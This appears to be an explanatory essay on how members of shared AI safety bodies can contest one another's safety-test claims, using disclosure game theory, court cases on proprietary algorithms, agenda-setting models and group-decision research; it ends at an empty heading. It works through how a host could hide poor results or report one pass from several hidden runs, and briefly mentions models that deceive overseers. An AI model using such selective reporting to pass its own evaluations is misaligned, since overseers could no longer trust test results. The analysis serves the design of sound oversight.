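# Verification and unequal information in multi-party AI safety bodies

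## What does it take to contest a claim in a shared AI body?

A shared AI body, or consortium, is an organisation in which several governments, companies or institutes jointly test, regulate or develop AI systems. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a consortium as a group of entities, not necessarily alike, that can do together what would be difficult or impossible for any of them alone. A member is any party with a formal place in the body, whatever weight its vote carries. Members ask one another to act on claims, such as that a model passed a safety test, and the member making a claim usually knows more about it than the members that must act on it. Economists call this an information asymmetry.

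Contesting a claim means challenging it with reasons or evidence before the body acts on it. A member who cannot do this has to accept the claim on trust or reject it on suspicion. Few researchers have studied the problem under a single name, and the evidence comes from game theory, joint AI tests, shared benchmarks, arms control and accident investigation. Much of the evidence on what a challenger needs comes from lawsuits.

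### Three kinds of shared body

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is one network of government institutes that run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a member, and its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members, which are in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The institutes agree on guidance for matters such as benchmark choice, scoring and record-keeping so that their results are easier to compare.

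In an industry standards body, developers write their own safety rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They intend it to work without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The authority's main task would be to set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. The companies have not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

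Joint projects to build advanced AI are so far only proposals. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium of states that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, while its signatories enforced a moratorium on all other such work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) In a project like this, the body would own the model, and most member states would presumably depend on the body's staff and the state housing the computers for information about the model.

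### A body with five members

Suppose that a shared body has five members, A, B, C, D and E. A is the host member, which holds the model, the computers and the test records, and runs the safety test. B can send the model prompts through an interface and read the answers, but cannot look inside the model or at A's records. C, D and E receive a written report. A claims that the model passed, and the five must decide whether to act on that claim.

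The others can have a problem even if A is honest. A may have made a mistake or chosen an easy test in good faith, and C would find an honest error as hard to discover as a deception.

### Four inequalities

The five members differ in more than one respect. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studied lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and identified seven sources of asymmetry between the companies that control a system and the people who challenge it: access to the model, data, documentation, logs of the system in use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a party to hand over evidence. A shared body may have nobody with that power, which would make access harder to get than in court. However, its members can write duties to share into the founding agreement, which strangers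 in a lawsuit cannot do.

The first four items on the list make up unequal access to data and models. A challenger may get a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal activations, or only its outputs. Data includes training data and the questions in a benchmark. Documentation records why the developers built the system as they did, which outsiders can seldom infer from its behaviour. In the example, A has all of this, B has the outputs, and C, D and E have only the report. The holder can often give respectable reasons for limiting access. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over training data, Meta explained that it withheld the composition of its training data for competitive reasons, and the court limited the exchange of evidence to data from the later stages of training because the raw dataset was much larger.

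Expertise, computing power and infrastructure determine what a member can do with the material it gets. Cen and colleagues observe that these three are discussed less than access to models, although they matter as much in a dispute. Capacity is very uneven between countries. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. D and E receive the same report from A, but if D employs forty evaluation specialists and E none, D may notice that the test left out an obvious line of attack and E will not. Specialised public institutes face such limits too. AISI reports that the French institute in the government network has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. It recommends that they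 first identify which results would change the decision, then begin with light tests and go deeper only where those tests find something.

Control of the agenda is a third inequality, and it is not among the seven. In a lawsuit the plaintiff frames the complaint and a judge sets the timetable, but in a shared body one member may do both. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) consider licensed outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. They write that the leading developers now largely decide what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that letting developers pick their own evaluators could set off a race to the bottom, and suggested that a consortium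 assign the evaluators instead. In the example, A chose the test, so even a completely accurate report of the result may not answer the questions that B, C, D and E have.

Members also see different amounts of the results. A sees every run of the test, B sees only the responses to its own prompts, and the other three see only what A wrote down. Some of this difference is deliberate and defensible. Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible among evaluators while holding back datasets on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and details of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers and spoil later tests.

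Fixing one of these inequalities can leave the others unchanged. If A sends E the complete test logs, E can see more of the results but still has too few specialists. If the body pays for more computing power for B, B can run more queries, but A still chooses the test on which the body votes.

### Five conditions for contesting a claim

A member that wants to contest A's claim has to know that A made it, see the evidence, be able to repeat or probe the test, have standing to object, and get an answer before the body decides. A challenge can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. The cases below, all of which Cen and colleagues discuss, illustrate the conditions one at a time, although in several of them the challenger lacked more than one.

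Canadian immigration officers use a tool named Chinook, which displays applicants' details in condensed form and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. An officer who finds the evidence insufficient may refuse the application outright, but one who doubts the applicant's honesty must first raise the concern with the applicant. In *Jahanian v. Canada*, a lawyer argued that the ready-made reasons led officers to record doubts about honesty as insufficient evidence. If she is right, some applicants are accused of dishonesty without being told, and they cannot answer the accusation however good their evidence is.

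Members of a shared body would normally know that A had said "passed", but they might not know what the word covered. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version of the system, its permitted uses and operating conditions, and a list of what the evaluators left out. Without those details, C could spend a month disputing a claim about a model that A has since changed.

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin court sentenced a defendant with the help of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. The defendant could read his risk scores and check the personal details used to produce them, but he could not see how the program turned those details into scores. He took his objection to the state's supreme court, which held in 2016 that the scores, the inputs and earlier validation studies gave him enough information. The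 court did require future reports containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning, including a statement that the program had not been validated on Wisconsin's population. The warning tells judges that a score may be wrong, but it gives a defendant no way to show an error in his own case. A section on limitations in A's report would leave C in much the same position.

Even extensive published descriptions of a method may not let outsiders test it. TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a given person. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a Californian appeal court refused a defendant the source code because patents, articles and validation studies already explained the method. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies cited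 in its support. The defence could also point to FST, a program that used the same general method. Auditors who read its source code had found that it discarded weakly informative stretches of DNA, which the documentation did not show and which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. They had the code only because a court in an earlier case had ordered its release. *Pickett* is the exception, as courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the code.

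These refusals tend to be circular. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which the challenger cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would provide, and the holder has no duty to grant access until the request is justified. They call the result the privatization of proof. In the example, D asks A for the safety test transcripts, and A asks what grounds D has for doubting the report. D has none, because it has only the report, which A wrote. FST broke the circle in *Pickett* by supplying evidence from outside the developer's control. B could supply such evidence to C, D and E if the rules allow B to share what its queries turn up.

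Standing is the right to bring an objection and have the body deal with it. *Huskey v. State Farm* concerns a narrower form, the right to object on behalf of a group. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer examined Black policyholders' claims more harshly than those of white policyholders. Their complaint cites a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but says individual employees handled the claims at their own discretion. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, individual discretion does not give plaintiffs enough in common to sue as a class, so if State Farm's argument succeeds, the two homeowners must each sue alone. A disparity between groups is hard to demonstrate from a single file. A shared body would create the same obstacle if it let a member dispute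 only findings about models deployed in its own territory, because C might have good evidence that A's test was weak but no opportunity to present it.

The last condition is that an objection be resolved while the answer can still make a difference. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the plaintiffs say that a health insurer used an algorithm to override physicians on whether elderly patients should receive care after leaving hospital. Public reporting put the algorithm's error rate at roughly 90%, though that figure has not been established in court. Many of the patients were old enough that they could die before an appeal ended, and one plaintiff is the estate of a man who has died. A federal court has let the claims for breach of contract go forward, but winning them cannot give him the care. The five members would face the same problem if C filed an objection on Monday and A answered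 it a month after the model's release. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers already demand results from outside evaluators on very short deadlines. Delay can also destroy evidence, because once a developer updates or retires a model, nobody may be able to examine the version that caused the dispute.

### Equal access and equal ability to check

Giving every member the same access can still leave some at a disadvantage. The newspapers that sued OpenAI over its training data received close to equal access. OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search the training sets for their articles. But OpenAI knew far better how the data was organised, and the newspapers bore the labour and the risk of error. The New York Times said that it spent more than 150 hours on the search. Then the programs and search results on one of the machines disappeared,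 and each side blamed the other. The parties have since moved to a different method, in which OpenAI searches the data for web addresses and six-word sequences that the newspapers supply.

Equal access is therefore a different aim from equal ability to check. If A copied the model and all its records to the other four members, E, with no specialists and few computers, could do little with them, and five sites would have to guard a model that may be dangerous. Suppose instead that A kept the model, and that C, D and E jointly appointed an evaluator who ran tests of their choosing on A's computers and reported to all of them. Access would remain very unequal, but the three would be much better able to find out whether A's claim was true.

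The second arrangement relies on swapping one kind of access for another. Cen and colleagues argue that most kinds can be swapped. They say limited access to a model may matter less if the challenger gets fuller documentation and enough computing power to test systematically, and supervised testing can sometimes replace the release of source code. They base this on legal cases and on reasoning about what each kind of access reveals, but they did not measure how much a challenger loses in the exchange. The loss can be large, as with FST, whose documentation gave no hint of the flaw that the code revealed. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the claim and how it could be false.

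The best aim for a shared body is symmetric verification, in which every member can check a claim to the same standard, whoever made it. Members do not all have to see the same data. A practical test is to suppose that A's claim is false and ask how likely each of the other members would be to discover this in time. If B would probably find out and E almost certainly would not, verification is not symmetric, even if both received identical files. The same standard applies to claims made by weaker members. If C announces that it has found a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, A must be able to reproduce the result, so C cannot withhold the prompt and expect the others to act.

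The idea builds on earlier work about claims that developers make to the outside world. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. They asked what a user, a regulator, an academic and a rival developer could each confirm, and they recommended public funding for academic computing power so that researchers outside industry could test companies' claims. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. For those claims, a body could easily meet a formal requirement of symmetry, because all its members would be equally unable to check. The common standard therefore has to be high enough to give members a real chance of discovering a false claim. Where no method meets that standard, the members must again decide how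 far they trust A.

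## Why can a member not simply discount what it is told?

A member that discounts a host's report instead of checking it can often correct for the host's bias, but it still lacks any evidence the host held back, and it penalizes an honest host for what a dishonest one might have done. For example, C knows that A, which holds the model and runs the safety test, wants the others to approve the model, so C could trust A's report somewhat less than a neutral one. Economists have studied this kind of correction since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and buyers in place of hosts and members. In their models, a careful member can often work out the right discount.

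### How silence can give the host away

The early results were optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, because anyone can check a statement after the sale. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer does not know how many are inside but knows the seller does. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take silence to mean the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best to state the true number.

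Economists call this unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only the students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would gain by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, and those just above it have reason to do the same. This continues until anyone who stays silent can be assumed to have a 2.0.

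Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version in which a salesman holds N pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport any. His report must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of the product's quality as the full data would, since otherwise he would have shown the full data. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if some reports made the buyer too optimistic, others would have to make him too pessimistic, and the salesman never chooses those. Every report must therefore produce the same estimate as the full data would.

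If this worked in a shared body, C, D and E would need very little access, only enough to know that A ran the test and could not fake the score. They would then treat a missing score as the worst possible one, so A would publish whatever score it had. But Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this requirement by making N uncertain and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

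### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Investors therefore cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, which lets managers with bad news stay silent.

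The same reasoning gives a precise answer for A's safety test. Suppose the model's score is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and A wants the others to expect as high a score as possible. Let p be the chance that A never ran the test. If A has a score, it publishes only if that score is higher than the one the others expect when A says nothing. That expected score is therefore the cut-off, T, below which A hides the result.

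A may be silent for two reasons. With probability p there was no test, and the expected score is the plain average, 1/2. With probability (1 − p)T there was a test and the score fell below T, in which case it averages T/2. Weighting the two cases gives

T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

Multiplying out leaves (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p).

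If a test exists with probability 0.7, then p is 0.3 and A hides every score below about 0.35. If a test exists with probability 0.9, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. The cut-off reaches zero, and unravelling returns, only when the others are certain that A ran the test. Because the cut-off depends on the square root of p, it stays well above zero even when p is small. When the others are 99% sure that A ran the test, A can still hide the lowest 9% of scores.

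Across many such hosts, the members' estimates of the scores are right on average, but they are wrong for particular hosts, which is what matters to a body deciding about one model. Of 1,000 hosts with p at 0.3, about 548 would stay silent. About 300 of these have no result and about 248 are hiding a bad one, and the members have to value all of them at 0.35. This benefits a host with a score of 0.05 and hurts one that never tested its model, because the untested model would have scored 0.5 on average.

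Smith notes that p can also include the chance that a manager has information but no credible way to convey it. This matters for AI because a host may have a good reason to withhold results, such as a security law or the risk of helping attackers. If A could not release its score half the time, regardless of how good it was, the cut-off would rise to about 0.41. Every legitimate ground for secrecy therefore makes bad results somewhat easier to hide, even if nobody abuses that ground.

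If publishing is costly, silence can also be ambiguous even when everyone knows that a test took place. In the standard model, which Smith goes through, A publishes only if its score beats the value of silence by more than the cost. With evenly spread scores the cut-off is twice the cost, so a cost worth 0.1 points of score would hide everything below 0.2. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations in one model, where only the sender knows how costly disclosure would be. In that model, when the costs are low or the underlying quality is very uncertain, more doubt about the costs makes disclosure less likely. It would therefore help C to know what publication would cost A. The paper also shows that full disclosure can still occur when the cost is positive, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common.

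Making disclosure compulsory may not solve the problem. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, models firms that have a legal duty to reveal material information but still weigh the cost of complying against the penalty they would pay if caught. A shared body could penalize a member for hiding a test only if someone found out that the test existed, which the other members could not do in the first place.

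### What a single pass is worth

Safety tests often produce a pass or a failure instead of a score, and a host can run them more than once. Suppose that a safe model passes a run 95% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time, and that members initially think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Out of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, 95 safe models and 50 unsafe ones would pass a single run on average. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a model that has passed one honestly reported run is therefore safe with probability 95/145, or about 66%.

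Suppose A can run the test up to five times in private and reports a pass as soon as it gets one. Nearly every safe model would then pass, but so would about 97 of the 100 unsafe ones, because an unsafe model fails all five runs only 1 time in 32. The same report, "the model passed", now supports only about a 51% belief that the model is safe. The table applies this method to six cases, with counts rounded to whole models.

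| What the members see | Safe models giving this result, per 100 | Unsafe models giving this result, per 100 | Belief that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on the only run | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| One pass, picked from up to five hidden runs | 100 | 97 | 51% |
| The best four of five runs, all passes | 98 | 19 | 84% |
| All five runs, with five passes | 77 | 3 | 96% |
| All five runs, with one failure | 20 | 16 | 57% |
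| All five runs, with two failures | 2 | 31 | 6% |

If C knows that A picked the pass, C can calculate the 51% and avoid being misled, but it has still learned almost nothing. Suppose that A's first four runs were failures and the fifth was a pass. A should then put the probability that the model is safe at about 1 in 5,000, while C, even after discounting perfectly, puts it at 51%. C would learn more from a complete record with one failure in it than from a report in which A shows only the pass.

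More often C will not know how many times A ran the test. Suppose C thinks A is as likely to have run it once as to have run it up to five times. A reported pass then justifies about 57% confidence that the model is safe, which is too low if A ran the test once and too high if A kept trying. A also has little reason to stop after one run, because the other members will discount a pass anyway and even an unsafe model will almost always pass at least once in five attempts.

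The 51% figure depends on the body accepting only one result from A. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N observations. The salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If A were free to submit all five runs, and everybody knew there had been five, members would infer from a single reported pass that the other four had failed, so A would gain nothing by hiding them. A reporting form with room for only one result removes this pressure to disclose the rest.

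Discounting also fails when the other members do not know how many runs A made. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models with this kind of uncertainty. One of them, by Shin in 2003, is close to A's position: the evidence consists of two-valued signals, and the sender may show any subset of them. In all of the models, the sender cannot prove that it has nothing more to show, and unravelling fails. The paper gives the example of a trading record that began during a private trial period. Investors do not know how long the period lasted, so a trader with a long record can leave out some poor returns and pass off the rest as a short record. Similarly, A can make five runs and report one as if it were the only one.

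The calculations assume that, given whether the model is safe, the result of each run is independent of the others. But repeated runs of one test on one model may share a blind spot, in which case five passes would justify less than 96% confidence that the model is safe.

### When selected or secret tests tell members more

Selected evidence is not always worse than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random set of results with one who sees the same number of results, chosen as the best from a larger set. Which evaluator does better depends on how the random error in the results is distributed.

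Suppose that A's model has either a high or a low true quality, and that the members see a single score with a normally distributed error. The two qualities are one standard deviation of that error apart. With a cut-off halfway between them, the members wrongly approve about 31% of bad models and wrongly reject about 31% of good ones. If they see the best of five scores instead, they can raise the cut-off so that they still approve 31% of bad models but reject only about 15% of good ones. They do better because they can allow for the upward bias from picking the best score, and because best scores vary less from one model to the next than single scores do.

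With exponential error the result is reversed. Scores are then never below the true quality but are sometimes far above it, so a low score is conclusive evidence against a model, but selection discards the low scores. If the members set their cut-off so that they never reject a good model, they approve about 37% of bad models when they see one random score and about 90% when they see the best of five.

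This is less reassuring for a shared body than it may seem. The members have to know how many scores A chose from and how the error behaves. The 2018 working version by Di Tillio and colleagues states the main result for selection that the evaluator anticipates, and treats uncertain and unanticipated selection as extensions. The kind of selection also matters. With normally distributed error, members gain from seeing the best of several scores but lose if they see only scores that cleared a fixed bar. In the pass-or-fail example, only a failure becomes more informative. If A tried five times and still reports a failure, the model is almost certainly unsafe. A pass, which A can usually report after several tries, becomes nearly worthless as evidence.

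Secrecy about testing can also help members, at least in one model. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who must pay to gather evidence and then decides whether to pay an outside firm to certify it. The receiver is never worse off when the sender gathers evidence covertly rather than openly, and is strictly better off whenever covert gathering produces any evidence. A plausible reason is that when members can't see whether a host has tested, they may suspect that its silence hides bad results, which gives it more reason to test than if they could see it had no results to hide. The benefit disappears if evidence or certification is too expensive, because the sender then learns nothing. Thorough testing of a frontier model may well be that expensive.

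A host can also choose what to find out before it decides what to reveal. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models senders who learn in private. It gives conditions under which making more of their information verifiable helps them, and others under which it may harm them. Some hosts may therefore have selfish reasons to welcome better checks, and others to resist them.

### Can a rival member bring out the rest?

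If C cannot recover the missing evidence by reasoning, another member with opposing interests might supply it. Courts rely on something similar when each side presents its own case. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings all the relevant information before a decision-maker. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and understands what the parties want may not need competition, because unravelling can work with a single party. If the decision-maker lacks this knowledge or skill, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

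Those parties compete by providing verifiable information, so a rival must have some to provide. Suppose A ran the test five times and got four passes and one failure. If B has seen the same five runs and wants to delay the release, A will present the passes and B will present the failure. Although neither is even-handed, C, D and E now have the full record and can arrive at 57%. If B has never seen A's runs, it can argue against A but has no evidence to present.

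B could run the test itself, since it can send the model prompts, but its results would also need a discount. If B made up to five attempts and reported only that it had found a failure, the belief that the model is safe should fall from 50% to about 19%. If B had instead committed to reporting a single run whatever the result, a failure would lower that belief to about 9%. The difference is smaller than in A's case because safe models rarely fail, so B has to search harder for misleading evidence than A does. If everyone knows that B ran five tests looking for failures and found none, the belief that the model is safe rises to about 96%.

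The members' interests may not be opposed either. B may be a developer that will submit its own model next month and wants a lenient precedent. Two governments may both want the model released because their industries expect to use it. In such cases, B might have the right evidence and prefer not to use it.

Grossman described one further substitute, for claims that are too costly to explain or verify. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still guarantee it against breakdown, and a lawyer can take a fee that depends on winning. Such promises are more expensive to keep for sellers of poor products, and in Grossman's model any seller who offers less than a full guarantee reveals that its product is poor. A could likewise promise to compensate the other members for harm that the AI model causes after release. But the guarantee works only if people can observe the harm and A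 can pay for it. A could probably not pay for the worst harms that members worry about, so a careless host could make the same promise at no greater expense than a careful one.

### What these models take for granted

All of this depends on members reasoning well. In the earlier case, where A has a score with probability 0.7, suppose the other members treated silence as no news and valued a model at 0.5 whenever A reported no score. A would then hide every score below 0.5, and the models without a reported score would average about 0.37. Even if A were certain to have a score, members who did not infer that silence meant a low score would let A hide the entire lower half. D, with its forty specialists, may get this right while E, with none, does not, and both have a vote.

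To discount what it is told, a member also has to know what the host wants. In the models above, A always wants the others to view its AI model more favourably. *Strategic Argumentation* considers an adviser who may be honest or may have an agenda, and who cannot lie but can choose which arguments to present. A host in a shared body might want approval for its own model, or it might want to make a type of model look dangerous so that rivals cannot build one. If C does not know which motive the host has, it does not know in which direction to correct.

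The models can also overstate how often parties hide bad news. They predict that parties do so whenever they can, but Smith points out that company managers often reveal bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do. Managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, to give the seller the strongest motive for hiding things. Members of a shared body meet repeatedly, and A might therefore report a failure today so that others believe its passes next year. None of these models describes AI testing, and it is an open question how far reputation would restrain an AI host.

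Finally, members need to know how good the test is. The 66% figure for one honest pass assumes that an unsafe model passes half the time. If unsafe models pass 90% of the time, one honest pass brings belief to only 51%, the same as the pass that A picked from five hidden runs of the harder test. Five passes out of five, with every run disclosed, would bring it to about 57%. If A chose the test, it can therefore disclose every result and still tell the others very little.

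## How does control of the agenda limit dispute?

A member can receive every document it asks for and still be unable to dispute a claim if the body never takes up the question it wants to raise. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a body takes up, in what form and when. In the five-member body, A has this power if it chooses the test, sets the date of the vote and writes the text the others vote on.

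### What the holder of the agenda decides

Suppose A tests whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and sends everyone the full record. C is more worried that the model deceives its overseers. C may find no fault in the record, but nothing in it bears on deception. Lawmakers also choose which risks are checked. Kalkar and colleagues note that American laws and bills on independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest developers. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require such developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk. An employer may learn little from these audits about whether a model is fit to screen job applicants.

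A can also choose which version of a model evaluators test. If a finding covers only the tested version, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, someone has to decide which later changes are large enough to need a new test. If A decides, it can leave the others with a complete record of a version no longer in use. Whoever leads a joint testing exercise, or decides which models count as frontier models, has similar power over what members can dispute.

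The choice of limit can decide the result. A model that assists with 4 of 100 harmful requests passes if the limit is 5 and fails if the limit is 3. A member that sets the limit after seeing the score therefore chooses the result, even though every member has the same score.

Timing matters most to members with few staff. Suppose A releases 10,000 test transcripts on a Friday for a vote on Monday, and a specialist can read 100 a day. D's forty specialists could read them all in two and a half days, but if C has only two specialists, they would need fifty days.

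Finally, whoever drafts the conclusion chooses its wording. "The test found no dangerous capability" and "the test was too short to rule out a dangerous capability" may describe the same record, but members will probably act differently on them. More access does not necessarily give outsiders a say in the wording. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten those evaluators' independence.

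### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a party gains when it alone can make proposals. Their main example is a local budget vote. A school board proposes a sum, residents vote yes or no, and if they vote no, spending reverts to a level set by law. Residents cannot put a different sum on the ballot.

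The same model can describe a vote on how strict safety tests should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the current rule is 2, and each member votes for whichever option is closer to the level it wants. The median member wants 5, two members want stricter tests, and two want more lenient ones. If anyone could make proposals, 5 would beat every other level in a head-to-head vote.

Now suppose that only the chair can make a proposal, nobody can amend it, and the chair wants 9. A proposal of 9 would fail because it is four steps from the median member's preferred 5, while the current rule is only three steps away. A proposal of 8 is also three steps away, so the median member is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, so 8 passes. If indifferent members voted no, the chair could propose 7.9 instead. A majority would have preferred 5 to either proposal, but members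 can vote only on what the chair proposes.

A chair who is content with 2 can keep the item off the agenda, and the rule then stays at 2 even though a majority wants stricter tests. Romer and Rosenthal did not analyse this case, because their agenda setter always wants to spend more, but it follows from the same assumptions. Keeping items off the agenda is probably the greater danger when the host sets the agenda and wants light testing, since the other members have no proposal to argue against.

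The chair's power depends on the fallback rule, which applies if the vote fails. The table gives the results for five such rules, assuming the median member still wants 5.

| Rule if the vote fails | Rules a majority would accept | Result if the chair wants 9 | Result if the chair wants 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | 5 |
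| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 3 |

The further the fallback is from what the median member wants, the more the chair can get. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters may be better off if the law lets the agenda setter spend some money without their approval, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. In a shared body, the worst fallback may be that A releases the model untested. The others would then accept a weak test, as in the first row, where a chair who wants a strictness of 2 gets it. If a standard test of strictness 4 applied whenever members failed to agree, the same chair could not get a test weaker than 4.

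The right to amend proposals is of limited use to members unless they can also put items on the agenda, because a chair who expects an unwelcome amendment can propose nothing. Suppose the current rule is 2 and the chair wants 3. Without amendments, the chair proposes 3 and wins. With amendments, the chair expects the others to change any proposal to 5, which is further from 3 than 2 is, so the chair proposes nothing and the rule stays at 2.

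The model assumes a single vote, an agenda setter who knows what everyone wants, and voters who do not form coalitions. Members of a standing body could reject 8 and wait for a better offer, though waiting helps little if A can release its model in the meantime. They could also vote strategically, by looking ahead to later votes. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes theory in which strategic voting considerably reduces the setter's power, but objects that this theory considers only one type of agenda. It argues that the setter's influence grows again when all the types permitted by common parliamentary practice are included.

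The chair may also need the vote of someone other than the median member. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and a proposed bridge, the decisive voter changes with the quality of the existing bridge. Weighted voting could likewise change whose support the chair needs. Romer and Rosenthal also see an advantage in a controlled agenda, because it always produces a decision, whereas open competition between proposals can cycle without reaching one.

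### Facts that never enter the discussion

Questions can also go unasked when nobody is trying to suppress them. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which included eight good points for the strongest candidate and four for each of the others. In some groups, every student read all the facts. In the rest, each student read all four of the strongest candidate's bad points but only a different two of his eight good points, though the group still had all the facts between them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best choice becomes apparent only when members combine what they know.

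Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose the strongest candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members, even though the students knew that others might have information they lacked. In one version of the divided condition, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Discussion did not improve the students' recall of facts that only one group member had read.

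Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if their members initially disagreed about the two weaker candidates. These groups chose the strongest candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that initially leaned towards one of those two, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement was therefore not enough to bring out the missing facts.

A fact that every member knows is more likely to come up in a meeting than a fact that only one member knows. If each of five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact in A's report, which all five have read, comes up about 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a result that only B has seen. A's report could therefore dominate the meeting even under a neutral chair.

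Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. They found that groups discussed substantially more shared information than unique information, according to *Consilience* (2026). *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in the same analysis, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. It also reports that larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts.

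The analysis also compared two measures of discussion, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) explain in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* How much members pooled their unique facts had a correlation of 0.56 with decision quality, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, while how much they concentrated on those facts had a correlation of only 0.25. In a separate experiment on choosing a teaching award winner, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality. A chair should therefore worry more about whether B's result comes up at all than about repetition of A's report.

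### Do delegations behave like student groups?

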